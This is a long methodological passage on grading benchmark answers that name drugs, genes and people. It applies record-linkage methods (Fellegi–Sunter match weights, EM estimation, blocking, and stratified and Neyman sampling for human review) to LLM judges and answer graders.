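A drug has a common name, such as aspirin, and a systematic name that describes its structure, in this case 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid. It may also have trade names and code names. *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* (2021) gives CGP-57148B and STI-571 as older names for the drug sold as Gleevec.

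Models are often poor at connecting such names. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, gave seven models of 7 to 72 billion parameters the systematic names of 896 approved drugs and asked for the common names. The models were right only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. The scoring accepted only one database's preferred name, so a model that replied "paracetamol" would get no credit if the database listed "acetaminophen". Some models failed often even when the question contained the preferred name. But strict scoring can't be the main cause of every model's low score. The chemistry model ChemDFM-v2.0 returned the preferred name 93.3% of the time when the question contained it and 3.8% of the time when the question had only the systematic name.

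In another test, closer to grading, Saadi and Wang asked models whether a common name and a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes a molecule's atoms and bonds, referred to the same molecule. When the name belonged to a different drug with a similar structure, the models rejected the match only 17.5% to 43.1% of the time. A judge with this weakness would make many false matches.

Software can often check whether systematic names refer to the same molecule. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one molecule can have several valid systematic names. Its grader uses OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into structures, and accepts any name that produces the intended molecule. In *NISPO* (2026), a naming tool generated names for 103 million molecules, and OPSIN recovered the original structure from 98.1% of those names. Names that a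 language model writes may be less regular and harder to convert. Trade names and code names don't describe a structure, so a grader has to look them up.

Genes have short official symbols, which naming committees sometimes change, and the old symbols remain in the literature. *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (Shang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could convert Ensembl database identifiers into gene symbols. GPT-4o was wrong 99% of the time without web access and right 99% of the time with it. It also made far fewer errors with web access when converting aliases to official symbols. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models may get more of these names right without web access, but looking up obscure names is still safer.

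A technical synonym has to be looked up in the right source. In an example from *BioHarness* (2026), a question used AGTIL, an outdated alias of the gene ASIP. Repeated searches of the research literature returned unrelated genes, while a gene-name database gave the answer immediately.

Normalisation can also cause errors with gene names. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) describes a question about the official symbol of "GalNAc-T4". The benchmark's answer was "POC1B-GALNT4", but a model that ignored capital letters answered "GALNT4". A grader that converts everything to lower case before looking up aliases could make the same mistake.

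A language model can suggest missing aliases, but its suggestions need checking. In *Bridging Lexical Divergence* (2026), only 72% of the pairs made from model-generated aliases for scientific terms were correct before filtering.

Biologists rename organisms too. In 2016 they moved the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* to a new genus and renamed it *Clostridioides difficile*. If an answer key from before the change lists only the old name, a grader may reject the current one.

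### One name for several things

The opposite error occurs when two things share a name. "Robin" means one bird in Britain and another in North America. Gene symbols are especially prone to this because researchers abbreviate different full names to the same few letters, as *Protein-coding genes in humans and model mammals (mouse, rat and pig)* explains. ARP1 can stand for actin-related protein 1 or angiopoietin-related protein 1, and *TrendyGenes, a computational pipeline for the detection of literature trends*, lists seven genes that share it. In 2005, *Thesaurus-based disambiguation of gene symbols* counted 2,911 ambiguous human gene symbols. They were 4.9% of all symbols but affected 17.5% of genes.

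The surrounding text usually shows which meaning is intended. *Disclosing ambiguous gene aliases by automatic literature profiling* (Coimbra, Vanderwall and Oliveira, 2010) uses this context to detect ambiguous aliases, because different names for one gene tend to appear in abstracts with similar vocabulary.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, measured how much context helps models match people's names. Their benchmark covers 84 people from the Mongol world, whose names appear in several languages and scripts. A model judges whether two mentions refer to the same person and may answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous". For 108 test pairs, Chen and Zhang also used historical sources to write a short description of each mention, with details such as dates, relatives and offices. No description could state that two names belonged to the same person.

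| Model | Names only: correct | Names only: "ambiguous" | Names and descriptions: correct | Descriptions only: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.4% | 64.8% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.5% | 93.5% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.6% | 95.4% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4% | 79.6% | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 94.4% |

The scores for names alone are low mostly because the models were cautious and answered "ambiguous", which counts as incorrect. On the full set of 316 test pairs, Luna, Sol and Gemini were right every time they chose "same" or "different".

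Five of the 108 pairs were different people with identical names, such as two people called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, the five models got none of the 25 verdicts right. Some of those verdicts may have been "ambiguous", the sensible reply for these pairs, rather than false matches. But Qwen never replied "ambiguous", so it must have judged each of the five pairs to be the same person. With the descriptions, the models got 24 of the 25 verdicts right and answered "ambiguous" for the other.

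A shared name can mislead a judge even when it has good evidence. Qwen's accuracy was 94.4% when it saw only descriptions and 88.0% when it also saw names. That drop could be due to chance, but all 13 errors it made with names and descriptions were false matches, and it had judged ten of those pairs correctly from the descriptions alone.

These results show what a judge can do with good evidence about both people, but an answer grader often has less. Readers normally use the question to work out whom a bare name refers to, so "Oghul Qaimish" is a fair answer to "Who became regent after the death of Güyük Khan?" The grader can tell that the name refers to the other Oghul Qaimish only if the reply includes a detail that doesn't fit the regent. Benchmarks that cover people with shared names could ask for an identifying detail, such as an office or a date of death.

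### Errors that fall unevenly across groups

Record linkers have long checked whether their errors affect some groups more than others. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) tested the rules that link hospital records in England on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care, where a separate registry showed which admissions belonged to the same patient. The rules missed 4.1% of true matches and falsely linked 0.2% of non-matches, which lowered the apparent readmission rate from 53.2% to 51.2%.

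Compared with white patients, Black patients had 3.6 times the odds of at least one missed match and 4.1 times the odds of a false match. For Asian patients, the odds were 1.35 and 3.2 times as high. Differences in the quality of the records are a more likely cause than unfamiliar names, which can't explain the gap because the rules used sex, date of birth, postcode and identity numbers.

Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, studied a method that does use names. People reviewed 62,000 pairs of records from Indiana by hand. The method's sensitivity varied by race, but the paper reports the lowest value as 0.85 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results. Some groups were very small, with only 30 pairs for Native Americans in one dataset and 47 in another.

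Linkage error rates often differ between groups, but not always. The review *Data Linkage* covers fourteen studies that compared ethnic or racial groups. Seven found lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference. In an Australian study, mothers born in Australia had the lower linkage rate, because more of them used private hospitals that did not record full names.

In a multilingual benchmark, uneven errors can look like differences in a model's ability. Suppose a model is equally accurate in English and Marathi. The judge's specificity is 97% in both languages, but its sensitivity is 96% in English and 80% in Marathi. The equation for the reported rate in the first section then gives these invented scores:

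| True score in both languages | Reported score, English | Reported score, Marathi | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6% | 18.4% | 3.2 points |
| 70% | 68.1% | 56.9% | 11.2 points |
| 90% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 14.4 points |

The gap grows with the true score, because a better model gives more correct answers for the judge to wrongly reject. If models improved equally in both languages, the benchmark would show Marathi scores falling further behind. The judge could also distort a comparison between two models with the same knowledge if one wrote Marathi names in Devanagari and the other in Latin letters.

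Unfair grading can also produce equal scores. If the judge's specificity in Marathi were 90%, a model with a true score of 30% would get a reported score of about 31% in both languages, because the judge's extra false matches in Marathi would offset the matches it missed. Benchmark authors therefore need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity for each language and script, and enough labelled answers from each to make those estimates.

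Better matching can reduce the unevenness. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* describes adding a second step to the English hospital rules that uses match weights instead of fixed combinations of details. This step reduced missed matches and made the estimated readmission rates less biased for ethnic minorities.

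## The Fellegi–Sunter model for weighing evidence of a match

Two records that share a date of birth are more likely to describe one person than two that share only a sex, because strangers often have the same sex. The model that Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969 measures how much more likely. It compares two records field by field, and each comparison has a result, such as "agree", "disagree" or "missing". Each result has two probabilities:

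- *m* is the probability of that result when the records are a true match;
- *u* is the probability of that result when they are not.

For an agreement, m depends mainly on how reliable the records are, and u depends on how often records agree by coincidence. The Australian Government's *Probabilistic Linking*, a guide for people who link official datasets, uses an m of 0.7 for address, because people move house, and a u of 0.01. For sex, it uses an m of 0.95 and a u of 0.5. The ratio m/u, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 70 for address and 1.9 for sex. A ratio above 1 is evidence for a match, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against one.

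To combine several fields, the model multiplies their ratios. It also needs the *prior odds*, which are the odds that a pair matches before anyone compares the fields:

posterior odds = prior odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

This multiplication assumes that the fields are *conditionally independent*, which means that an error in one field doesn't make an error in another more likely among true matches, and a chance agreement in one field doesn't make agreement in another more likely among non-matches.

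Adding is easier than multiplying, so record linkers take logarithms. The *match weight* of a result is log₂(m/u), and each extra point of weight doubles the odds. The total weight W is log₂(prior odds) plus the weights of all the fields, and

probability of a match = 2^W / (1 + 2^W)

A total of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a total of 3 means about 0.9 and a total of 7 means about 0.99.

A disagreement has its own weight, which depends mostly on how often true matches disagree. In an example from the *Relais User's Guide* (2014), the manual for linkage software from Istat, Italy's statistics institute, surnames agree in 91% of true matches and first names in 63%. A different surname therefore has a weight of −3.4, and a different first name has a weight of −1.4.

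### A worked example

In grading, the prior odds come from the share of the model's answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers one in ten hard questions correctly, so the prior odds are 1:9. One question asks who founded a town's first library. The answer key lists Katharina Meier, a botanist born in 1861, and the model names Catherine Meyer, a botanist born in 1868. The names and figures are invented.

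| Evidence | m | u | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | | | 1/9 | −3.2 |
| Name is a close variant | 0.25 | 0.01 | 25 | +4.6 |
| Occupation agrees | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | +3.2 |
| Birth year disagrees | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.053 | −4.2 |
| Total | | | 1.32 | +0.4 |

A close variant of the name is strong evidence of a match because so few wrong answers contain one, even though only a quarter of correct answers do. The final odds of a match are 1.32 to 1, a probability of 0.57. If the grader accepts pairs above 0.95 and rejects pairs below 0.05, it sends this pair to a person.

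Suppose the model had left out the birth year. Fellegi and Sunter give a missing field a weight of zero, so the total rises to 4.6, the probability rises to 0.96, and the grader accepts the answer. A model could therefore improve its score by omitting details it would probably get wrong. A weight of zero is right only if correct and wrong answers omit the detail equally often. Otherwise, "missing" should have its own m and u.

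The prior can also make grading unfair. If a stronger model, with a base rate of 90%, gave the same reply, the probability would be 0.99 and the grader would accept it without review. A benchmark that compares models can avoid this by using one prior for all of them, or by leaving the prior out and applying fixed thresholds to the evidence weight alone, which is 3.6 here.

### Two thresholds and a review zone

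Fellegi and Sunter's main theorem says where to put the thresholds. The user first fixes two error rates. One, μ, is the share of true non-matches that the rule may link. The other, λ, is the share of true matches that it may declare non-links. The rule then takes four steps:

1. List every possible combination of comparison results, in order of m/u from highest to lowest.
2. Link combinations from the top of the list, adding up their u probabilities, until the sum reaches μ.
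3. Declare combinations at the bottom non-links, adding up their m probabilities, until the sum reaches λ.
4. Send everything in between to clerical review.

Among rules that use the same comparisons and stay within both error rates, the Fellegi–Sunter rule sends the smallest share of pairs to human review. Linking pairs with a given combination of comparison results uses up the allowance for false matches in proportion to u and reduces the number of true matches left to review in proportion to m. Linking the combinations with the highest m/u first therefore avoids the most review for a given allowance. The rule may have to decide some borderline pairs at random to use up the allowances exactly.

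The proof does not use the prior odds, because the rule minimises review among matches and among non-matches separately. It doesn't require the fields to be independent either, as long as m and u are known for each whole combination. Independence matters in practice because there may be thousands of combinations, too many to estimate m and u for each one separately. The theorem assumes that the error rates are low enough to leave a gap between the thresholds, and it does not account for reviewers' mistakes.

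Both error rates are shares of the true matches or non-matches, not of the verdicts. With the 60 correct and 1,940 wrong answers from the first section, a μ of 1% would still allow about 19 false matches. Fellegi and Sunter suggest choosing the rates by weighing the harm from errors against the effort of review, and this calculation does depend on the prior.

Many users set thresholds on the posterior probability instead. By default, Istat's software classifies a pair as a match above 0.95 and a non-match below 0.90, so it would reject Catherine Meyer, at 0.57, without human review. Such a narrow review zone may be acceptable when the aim is to avoid false links, but an evaluation that also aims to find missed matches needs a much lower bottom threshold.

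### Why agreement on a rare name counts for more

Suppose a share p of people have a certain surname. If the records are reliable, a true match will have that surname on both records with probability about p. For two unrelated people the probability is p², so the ratio is 1/p and the weight is −log₂ p.

McDonald's teaching slides give an example with 300,000 birth certificates, of which 600 have the surname Anderson and 30 have Rumplestilskin. Agreement on Anderson has a ratio of 500 and a weight of 9.0. Agreement on Rumplestilskin has a ratio 20 times as large, 10,000, and a weight of 13.3. A model that used one average u for all surnames would give too much weight to agreement on Anderson and too little to agreement on Rumplestilskin.

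In *Frequency-Based Matching in the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, Winkler tested this adjustment on two files from Los Angeles. The software declared 13,136 pairs to be matches, up from 12,455, mainly because it now linked pairs with rare names despite some disagreements in other fields. Winkler did not know which pairs were true matches, so some of the added matches could be false. The adjustment hardly helped on files from St Louis with a lot of missing data, where the software matched only slightly more than 300 of about 2,800 records with or without it.

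Misspellings can look like very rare names. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Term-Frequency Adjustments*, part of the documentation for its linkage software Splink, gives the example of "Siohban", a misspelling of Siobhan. Two records that shared this misspelling would get a very large weight, so Splink lets users set a minimum for u, such as 1 in 1,000.

For a grader, u should be the probability that a wrong answer to the question agrees with the reference answer on a field, not the probability that a random person's name does. If a question asks for the sixth US president, John Quincy Adams, wrong answers will mostly be other presidents, one of whom was John Adams. Agreement on the surname is therefore much weaker evidence than its rarity among Americans would imply.

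### How the model grades partial agreement

The Australian guide compares the records of Jon Block and John Black, who have the same sex but different addresses and birth years. The total weight, without a prior, is −8.4 if the names count as a disagreement and +2.5 if they count as an agreement. Neither weight is right for two names that differ by a couple of letters.

The solution is to define several levels of agreement and estimate m and u for each. Cleaton, Hall and colleagues (2024) did this in *A case study of using Splink* to find people the 2021 census of England and Wales had counted twice. They calculated m from 23,434 confirmed duplicates. The table shows their levels for first names.

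| Comparison of first names | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same | 0.780 | 0.0015 | +9.0 |
| Jaro–Winkler similarity of at least 0.88, or names in swapped positions | 0.139 | 0.0014 | +6.7 |
| Edit-distance similarity of at least 0.401 | 0.078 | 0.024 | +1.7 |
| None of these | 0.003 | 0.973 | −8.4 |
| Missing | | | 0 |

The similarity score only assigns a pair to a level of agreement. The weight for that level depends on how often matching and non-matching pairs reach it, so the data determine how much a close but inexact match counts.

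The levels still have the weaknesses of spelling measures. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gives the Jaro–Winkler similarity of "Robert" and "Roberta" as 0.97, and that of "Robert" and "Bob" as only 0.50. Under the census levels, "Roberta" would therefore count as strong evidence of a match with "Robert", while "Bob" would count as strong evidence against one. A grader can add a separate level for listed aliases and place it above the spelling levels.

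### Limiting the pairs to compare

Two files of 100,000 records make 10 billion pairs. To avoid comparing them all, record linkers use *blocking*: they compare only records that share something, such as a month of birth. The census file had about 58 million records, or roughly 1.7 quadrillion pairs. Cleaton and colleagues wrote 42 blocking rules and compared any pair that satisfied at least one. One rule required the same region, initials, date of birth and sex. This left about 3 billion pairs, which Splink scored in around four hours.

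If the two records of a true match satisfy none of the rules, they are never compared and the match is missed. Newcombe and colleagues compared birth records only with marriage records that had the same Soundex codes for both surnames. In 1.6% of true links, a spelling difference had changed one of the codes. This is why record linkers usually run several rules based on different fields.

A benchmark rarely needs blocking, because the question already pairs each candidate answer with its reference. Blocking is useful when a grader has to search a large catalogue, as in Ravikumar's study of recommended films and toys. However good the match weights are, the grader can't accept an entry the search missed, so researchers need to measure those misses separately.

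### Estimating m and u without labels

If people have labelled a sample of pairs, m and u are simple proportions. Without labels, the usual method is *expectation–maximisation* (EM), which alternates between guessing which pairs match and re-estimating the probabilities. Smith and Elliot (2018), in *Improving record linkage via the application of Occam's razor*, set out the calculation:

1. Choose starting values for m and u in each field, and for p, the share of all pairs that match.
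2. Use them to calculate each pair's probability of being a match.
3. Count each pair as a fraction of a match, equal to that probability. The new m for a field is the share of these fractional matches that agree on it. The new u is the same share among the fractional non-matches, and the new p is the average probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

McDonald's slides include a table of 438,444 pairs of records from a census and a second file, blocked on month of birth. It gives the number of pairs for each of the sixteen possible patterns of agreement on surname, first name, day of birth and year of birth. The last column below, which is not in the slides, shows the probabilities that EM reaches from these counts.

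| Surname | First name | Day | Year | Pairs | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | agree | agree | 513 | over 99.9% |
| agree | agree | – | agree | 9 | 99% |
| agree | – | agree | agree | 19 | 98% |
| agree | agree | agree | – | 6 | 96% |
| – | agree | agree | agree | 9 | 85% |
| agree | – | – | agree | 17 | 3% |
| agree | agree | – | – | 14 | 1% |
| agree | – | agree | – | 22 | under 1% |
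| – | agree | – | agree | 43 | under 1% |
| – | – | agree | agree | 168 | under 1% |
| – | agree | agree | – | 102 | under 1% |
| one agreement or none (five patterns) | | | | 437,522 | close to 0% |

EM works here because true matches agree on several fields at once. If all the pairs were non-matches and agreement on each field were independent of the others, hardly any pairs would agree on all four, but 513 do.

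EM starts with 0.9 for every m, 1 in 1,000 for p, and u set to the share of all pairs that agree on each field. With these values, each of the nine pairs that agree on everything except surname has a 0.95 probability of being a match, so together they count as 8.5 matches and 0.5 non-matches. The probability falls to 0.85 as the estimates settle, because EM estimates that surnames disagree in only about 1.5% of matches. The final estimate is 555 matches, about one pair in 790. The u for day of birth is 0.033, close to the 1 in 31 expected by chance.

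These estimates also show the two-threshold rule at work. Suppose the user will accept one expected false link in the whole file and the loss of 0.25% of true matches. The rule links the top four patterns, which contain 547 pairs, and rejects every pattern with two agreements or fewer. That leaves nine pairs for a person to check. (Strictly, it would link one or two of the nine at random to use up the allowance.)

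EM fits two groups of pairs, assuming that the fields are independent within each, and these groups may not be the matches and the non-matches. Scanu, Tuoto and colleagues (2024), in *A proposal for the problem of matching probabilities estimation in record linkage*, tested EM on real records with known matches, using first name, surname, sex and month of birth. In two files of 200 records with 40 people in common, 62.5% of the true matches agreed on all four fields, but EM's estimate was 1.4%. The pairs it classed as matches mostly agreed on first name and sex, or on sex alone. First names usually indicate sex, so the two fields are not independent. Fellegi, in *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage*, uses the same two fields as an example and suggests combining them into one.

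When 160 of the 200 people were in both files, matches made up 0.4% of all pairs instead of 0.1%. EM's estimate was 55.8%, while the true figure was 66.9%. Matches are almost as rare in McDonald's table, but it has more of them and all four of its fields are informative.

EM's results also depend on the starting values, so someone has to check the results. Two of Cleaton and colleagues' three EM runs gave a negative weight to agreement on being in an opposite-sex marriage, so they used the third run for that field. With such adjustments, the distribution of scores was similar to the one based on confirmed duplicates.

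### Using match weights to grade answers

A grader could compare the parts of a name, the type of entity, dates and places as fields, and include an LLM judge's verdict as another field. Each field needs its own levels of agreement. If the question asks for a city, agreement on type is only weak evidence of a match, because nearly every wrong answer will also be a city. Disagreement on type is strong evidence that the answer is wrong.

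When the evidence is a judge's acceptance, m is the judge's sensitivity and u is one minus its specificity. The invented grader in the first section had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, so an acceptance has a weight of +4.9 and a rejection has a weight of −3.3. At that example's base rate of 3%, an accepted answer has a 48% probability of being right, which is the grader's precision. We can then use the model to calculate how much other evidence we need to conclude that an accepted answer is probably right.

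Unlike a bare verdict, a total weight lets researchers send doubtful answers to human reviewers and change the threshold without regrading. The total can also be broken down by field to explain a result. Splink draws a chart for each pair with one bar per field, so a reviewer can see that an answer failed because of, say, a birth year, and check whether the answer key has the year right.

The census project is good evidence that the weights rank pairs sensibly. People reviewed samples from twelve score bands and confirmed as matches 99.5% of pairs that scored 40 or more, 46% of those between 10 and 15, and none below −15. But the scores need calibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. Splink's total includes the prior, so a score of 10 should mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of a match, yet reviewers confirmed fewer than half of the pairs between 10 and 15.

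The main obstacle to using the model in grading is a lack of fields to compare. The Ministry of Justice's *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage* warns that Splink is not designed for a table that has only company names, and a short answer is similarly limited. In the worked example, the name alone would give a probability of 0.74. Extra fields make a large difference. When Newcombe's team added the couples' ages to their comparisons, the number of pairs with odds closer than 1,000 to 1 fell by two-thirds.

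EM also can't estimate m, u and p from a single field, because one yes-or-no field gives only one observed rate for three unknowns. Fellegi and Sunter's method for estimating them without labels needs at least three independent fields, which give seven observed proportions for seven unknowns.

Benchmark authors could create more fields by asking the model for identifying details and looking up the same details for the reference. In official records, a wrong birth year is usually a slip, but a model may give one for the right person because it hasn't learned the year. If correct answers had a wrong birth year 30% of the time instead of 5%, the match probability for Catherine Meyer would rise from 0.57 to 0.89. The m for such details therefore has to be estimated from models' answers, and it probably differs between famous and obscure people.

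Dependent fields can make weak evidence look strong. In one of McDonald's examples, a patient's admission is dated 31 December 2001 in the ambulance records and 1 January 2002 in the hospital's. The model counts two disagreements, one on the day and one on the year, even though both records may refer to the same night. With LLM judges, the model is more likely to overcount agreement. If a second judge always repeated the invented grader's verdict, counting both acceptances would raise the probability from 48% to 97% with no new evidence.

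A judge's verdict also depends on the spelling of the name, which the grader may already have counted. The safest approach is to treat spelling and verdict as one field, with levels such as "close spelling, judge accepts" and "close spelling, judge rejects", and to estimate m and u for each level from labelled answers. Fellegi and Sunter expected linkage to work despite some dependence when records contain plenty of identifying information, which short answers usually lack.

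Field-by-field comparison also treats the same name written in different scripts as a disagreement. Dasanaike built an alternative called EnsembleLink, which uses language models as well as spelling measures. It finds a short list of possible matches for each record, and four scorers then rate each possible match. A scorer gets more weight the more often its top choice is also the most popular choice among the four, so the method needs no labels. The software first converts names in other scripts to Latin letters. When Dasanaike left out this step, the spelling scorers gave nearly random values for pairs in different scripts, but accuracy fell only a little because the method gave those scorers less weight. EnsembleLink matched people, organisations and places across six languages and English better than a method that used GPT-5.2. But because the weights depend on agreement rather than accuracy,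 if three scorers make the same mistake, the method gives less weight to the one that is right.

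## Choosing which verdicts people should check

Benchmark authors can have people check only the doubtful verdicts, as in clerical review for record linkage. But reviewers make mistakes too, and the doubtful verdicts aren't a representative sample of all the grader's verdicts.

### How statistical offices review pairs

Yancey's slides, *Record Linkage*, compare matching done entirely by clerks with two US Census Bureau operations in which computers made most of the matches. Clerk-months are the number of clerks multiplied by the number of months.

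| | Clerks only | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share matched by computer | 0% | 70% | 75% |
| Clerks | 3,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Months | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clerk-months | 18,000 | 900 | 300 |
| False match rate | 5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Computer matching came with far less work and fewer false matches, but may not explain the whole change. Between 1988 and 1990, the share left for clerks fell by only a sixth, from 30% to 25%, while the number of clerks fell by two-thirds. The comparison doesn't include the number of records, so the 1990 job may have been smaller.

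People still do some of the matching. To estimate how many people the 2021 census of England and Wales missed, the Office for National Statistics ran a separate coverage survey and matched its records to the census. Software matched 93.1% of the people in the survey, and a team of 50 clerical matchers helped raise the figure to 97.3%. Matchers first saw the basic details of the records. They could then open further details such as occupation and alternative addresses, look at the rest of each household, or read a scan of the paper form. Every pair received two decisions, and a third settled any conflict. Experts then rechecked about 15% of the matches. Matches made by people came more often from areas where the census is hard to carry out, so omitting those matches would have biased the results.

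Other organisations give reviewers different evidence. In Western Australia, linkage officers see a doubtful pair of records alongside every other record already linked to either one, according to the health department's leaflet *Data Linkage*. Software also flags impossible combinations, such as a hospital visit after a death. *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records* (Sorsavanh, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how three reviewers in Laos used 21 written rules to look for duplicate records. They settled differences, such as two spellings of one name, by discussion.

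The evidence reviewers can see seems to matter a lot. In *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026) judged samples of 100 true matches and 100 non-matches that were hard to classify. The details they could see, such as names and addresses, mattered more than how varied the pairs were. Someone checking an answer grader should therefore see the question and any source document, and be able to look up unfamiliar names, instead of comparing the two answers alone.

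### Resolving doubtful verdicts and measuring errors

Which verdicts people should check depends on whether researchers want to correct as many wrong verdicts as possible or to know how often the grader is wrong.

The invented grader from the first section accepted 112 of 2,000 answers and rejected 1,888. People can check all 112 acceptances and find the 58 false matches. The six missed matches are harder to find because they are spread among 1,888 rejections. A random sample of 200 rejections has a 51% chance of containing none of them, which would make the grader's estimated sensitivity 100%. If the sample contains one, that answer represents 9.4 rejections and the estimate drops to 85%, so no sample of this size can give the true value of 90%.

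Now suppose that 150 of the rejected answers resemble the reference, and that these include five of the six missed matches. For correcting the scores, checking all 150 is better than checking the random 200. It takes less work and recovers five correct answers, leaving only one of the 60 correct answers marked wrong.

The same 150 answers can't measure the grader's sensitivity on their own. Reviewers found that 3.3% of them were correct. If researchers applied that rate to all 1,888 rejections, they would estimate 63 missed matches and a sensitivity of 46%. If they assumed instead that the 1,738 unreviewed rejections were all wrong, they would estimate a sensitivity of 92%. That is close to the truth only because the unreviewed answers happen to contain a single missed match. If they contained 20 correct answers that used unfamiliar aliases, sensitivity would be 68%, but the researchers would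 still report 92%.

### Weighting the sample

*Stratified sampling* can serve both purposes. Researchers divide the answers into groups, called *strata*, and take a random sample from each. They can check a larger share of the doubtful strata as long as they weight the results by the size of each stratum:

estimated number of correct answers = N₁p̂₁ + N₂p̂₂ + N₃p̂₃ + …

Here N₁ is the number of answers in the first stratum and p̂₁ is the share of its sample that reviewers judged correct. Dividing the total by the number of answers in all strata gives the estimated base rate. Summing over only the strata of rejected answers gives the estimated number of missed matches.

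In the invented example, researchers could check all 112 acceptances, all 150 rejections that resemble the reference, and a random 200 of the other 1,738 rejections. Each sampled answer then represents 8.7 answers. The sample has an 88% chance of containing no missed match, and in that case the estimate is 59 correct answers. Otherwise it is about 68. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average 60, the true number.

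However, finding no missed matches among the 200 is weak evidence that there are none. At the 95% confidence level, the other 1,738 rejections could contain as many as 24 missed matches, and the grader's sensitivity could be as low as 65%. Missed matches mattered less for ONS because it had roughly 448,000 true matches. Its reviewers checked 800 of the 12,221 survey records that remained unmatched and found 12 missed matches, which implies about 184 in total, so ONS could be confident that it had found more than 99.9% of the true matches. A benchmark on which models rarely succeed has few correct answers, so a few missed matches change the estimate a lot.

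### How many answers to check

Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, give the standard formula for the sample needed from one stratum:

n = z²p(1 − p)N / (z²p(1 − p) + w²(N − 1))

Here N is the size of the stratum, p is a guess at the share of matches in it, and w is the acceptable margin of error. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Suppose researchers guess that 10% of the 150 similar-looking rejected answers are matches and want to measure the share to within five percentage points. They need to check 73 answers, compared with 139 in a very large stratum. The formula includes a *finite-population correction*, which reduces the sample because checking a large part of a small group leaves little unknown.

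The formula is unreliable when matches are very rare, because its approximation fails when the sample contains only a few. It also gives a very small sample if the guess for p is close to 0 or 1. Lam and colleagues therefore keep their guess between 5% and 95%.

Sometimes researchers only need to show that a grader's errors are below a limit. The closer the errors are to that limit, the more verdicts people have to check. Shipsey and Edwards (2021), in *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy*, set out ONS's plans for a similar check. They expected about 60,000 unmatched survey records and could allow about 1,600 missed matches among them. If there were actually 1,000 missed matches, a sample of 470 records would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the total was under the limit. The sample would have to be 3,170 if there were 1,400 missed matches, and 9,730 if there were 1,500.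 At 1,600, reviewers would have to check every record.

### Dividing the work between strata

*Neyman allocation* divides a fixed number of reviews so that the overall estimate varies as little as possible. It gives more reviews to strata that are large or whose answers are harder to predict:

nₕ = n × Nₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) / the sum of Nₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) over all strata

In this formula, n is the total number of reviews and nₕ is the number for stratum h. The square root is largest when half the answers in a stratum are correct, and zero when all or none are. The table compares three ways to allocate 200 reviews among the 1,888 rejected answers. The last column shows the standard deviation of the estimated number of missed matches; the true number is six.

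| Rejected answers reviewed | Missed matches found, on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 0.6 | 7.1 |
| All 150 that resemble the reference, 50 others | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Neyman allocation: 79 that resemble the reference, 121 others | 2.7 | 4.2 |

Checking every similar-looking answer corrects the most verdicts, while Neyman allocation gives the most stable estimate. None of the three methods gives an estimate precise enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 85%, so researchers who need that precision have to check more answers.

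Neyman allocation also depends on guesses about error rates. If researchers assume that a stratum contains no missed matches, the formula gives it no reviews, so they won't discover any that exist. Shipsey and Edwards roughly doubled the error rates they had found in older data before using them to plan the sample. They divided about 222,000 automatic matches into two strata by match score. The lower-scoring stratum held only 8% of the matches but received 45% of the 20,282 planned reviews, because they expected a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 there and 1 in 100,000 in the other. By the same calculation, a sample that took the same fraction of each stratum would need about 61,000 reviews to be equally precise.

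Disagreement between two methods is another good basis for strata. In a trial on 2011 data, ONS matched records both by fixed rules and by match weights. The two methods contradicted each other on only 3,294 pairs, few enough for people to review them all. ONS planned to sample the 221,430 pairs that the rules linked but the weights left in the review zone. Both methods linked another 306,085 pairs. ONS checked 500 of the least certain of these, found no errors, and accepted the whole group without further review. An answer grader could do the same with a spelling rule and an LLM judge. Any answer that exact match accepts and the judge rejects is worth checking, and there will usually be few of them. Sampling some answers on which both methods agree is still wise, since they can share mistakes.

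### A sampling design with a persistent error

Neyman allocation minimises the error of one overall figure. Lam and colleagues also wanted accurate figures for particular groups, so their design sets a margin of error for each stratum. If that requires too many reviews, the design multiplies all the margins by the same factor. Doubling the margins cuts the number of reviews to roughly a quarter. Benchmark authors could set a separate margin for each language or script, since a grader's error rate may differ between them.

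The design also gives more reviews to ambiguous records. To measure ambiguity, it takes the probability that a record matches each of its candidates, assuming that it matches one of them, and calculates

effective number of candidates = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

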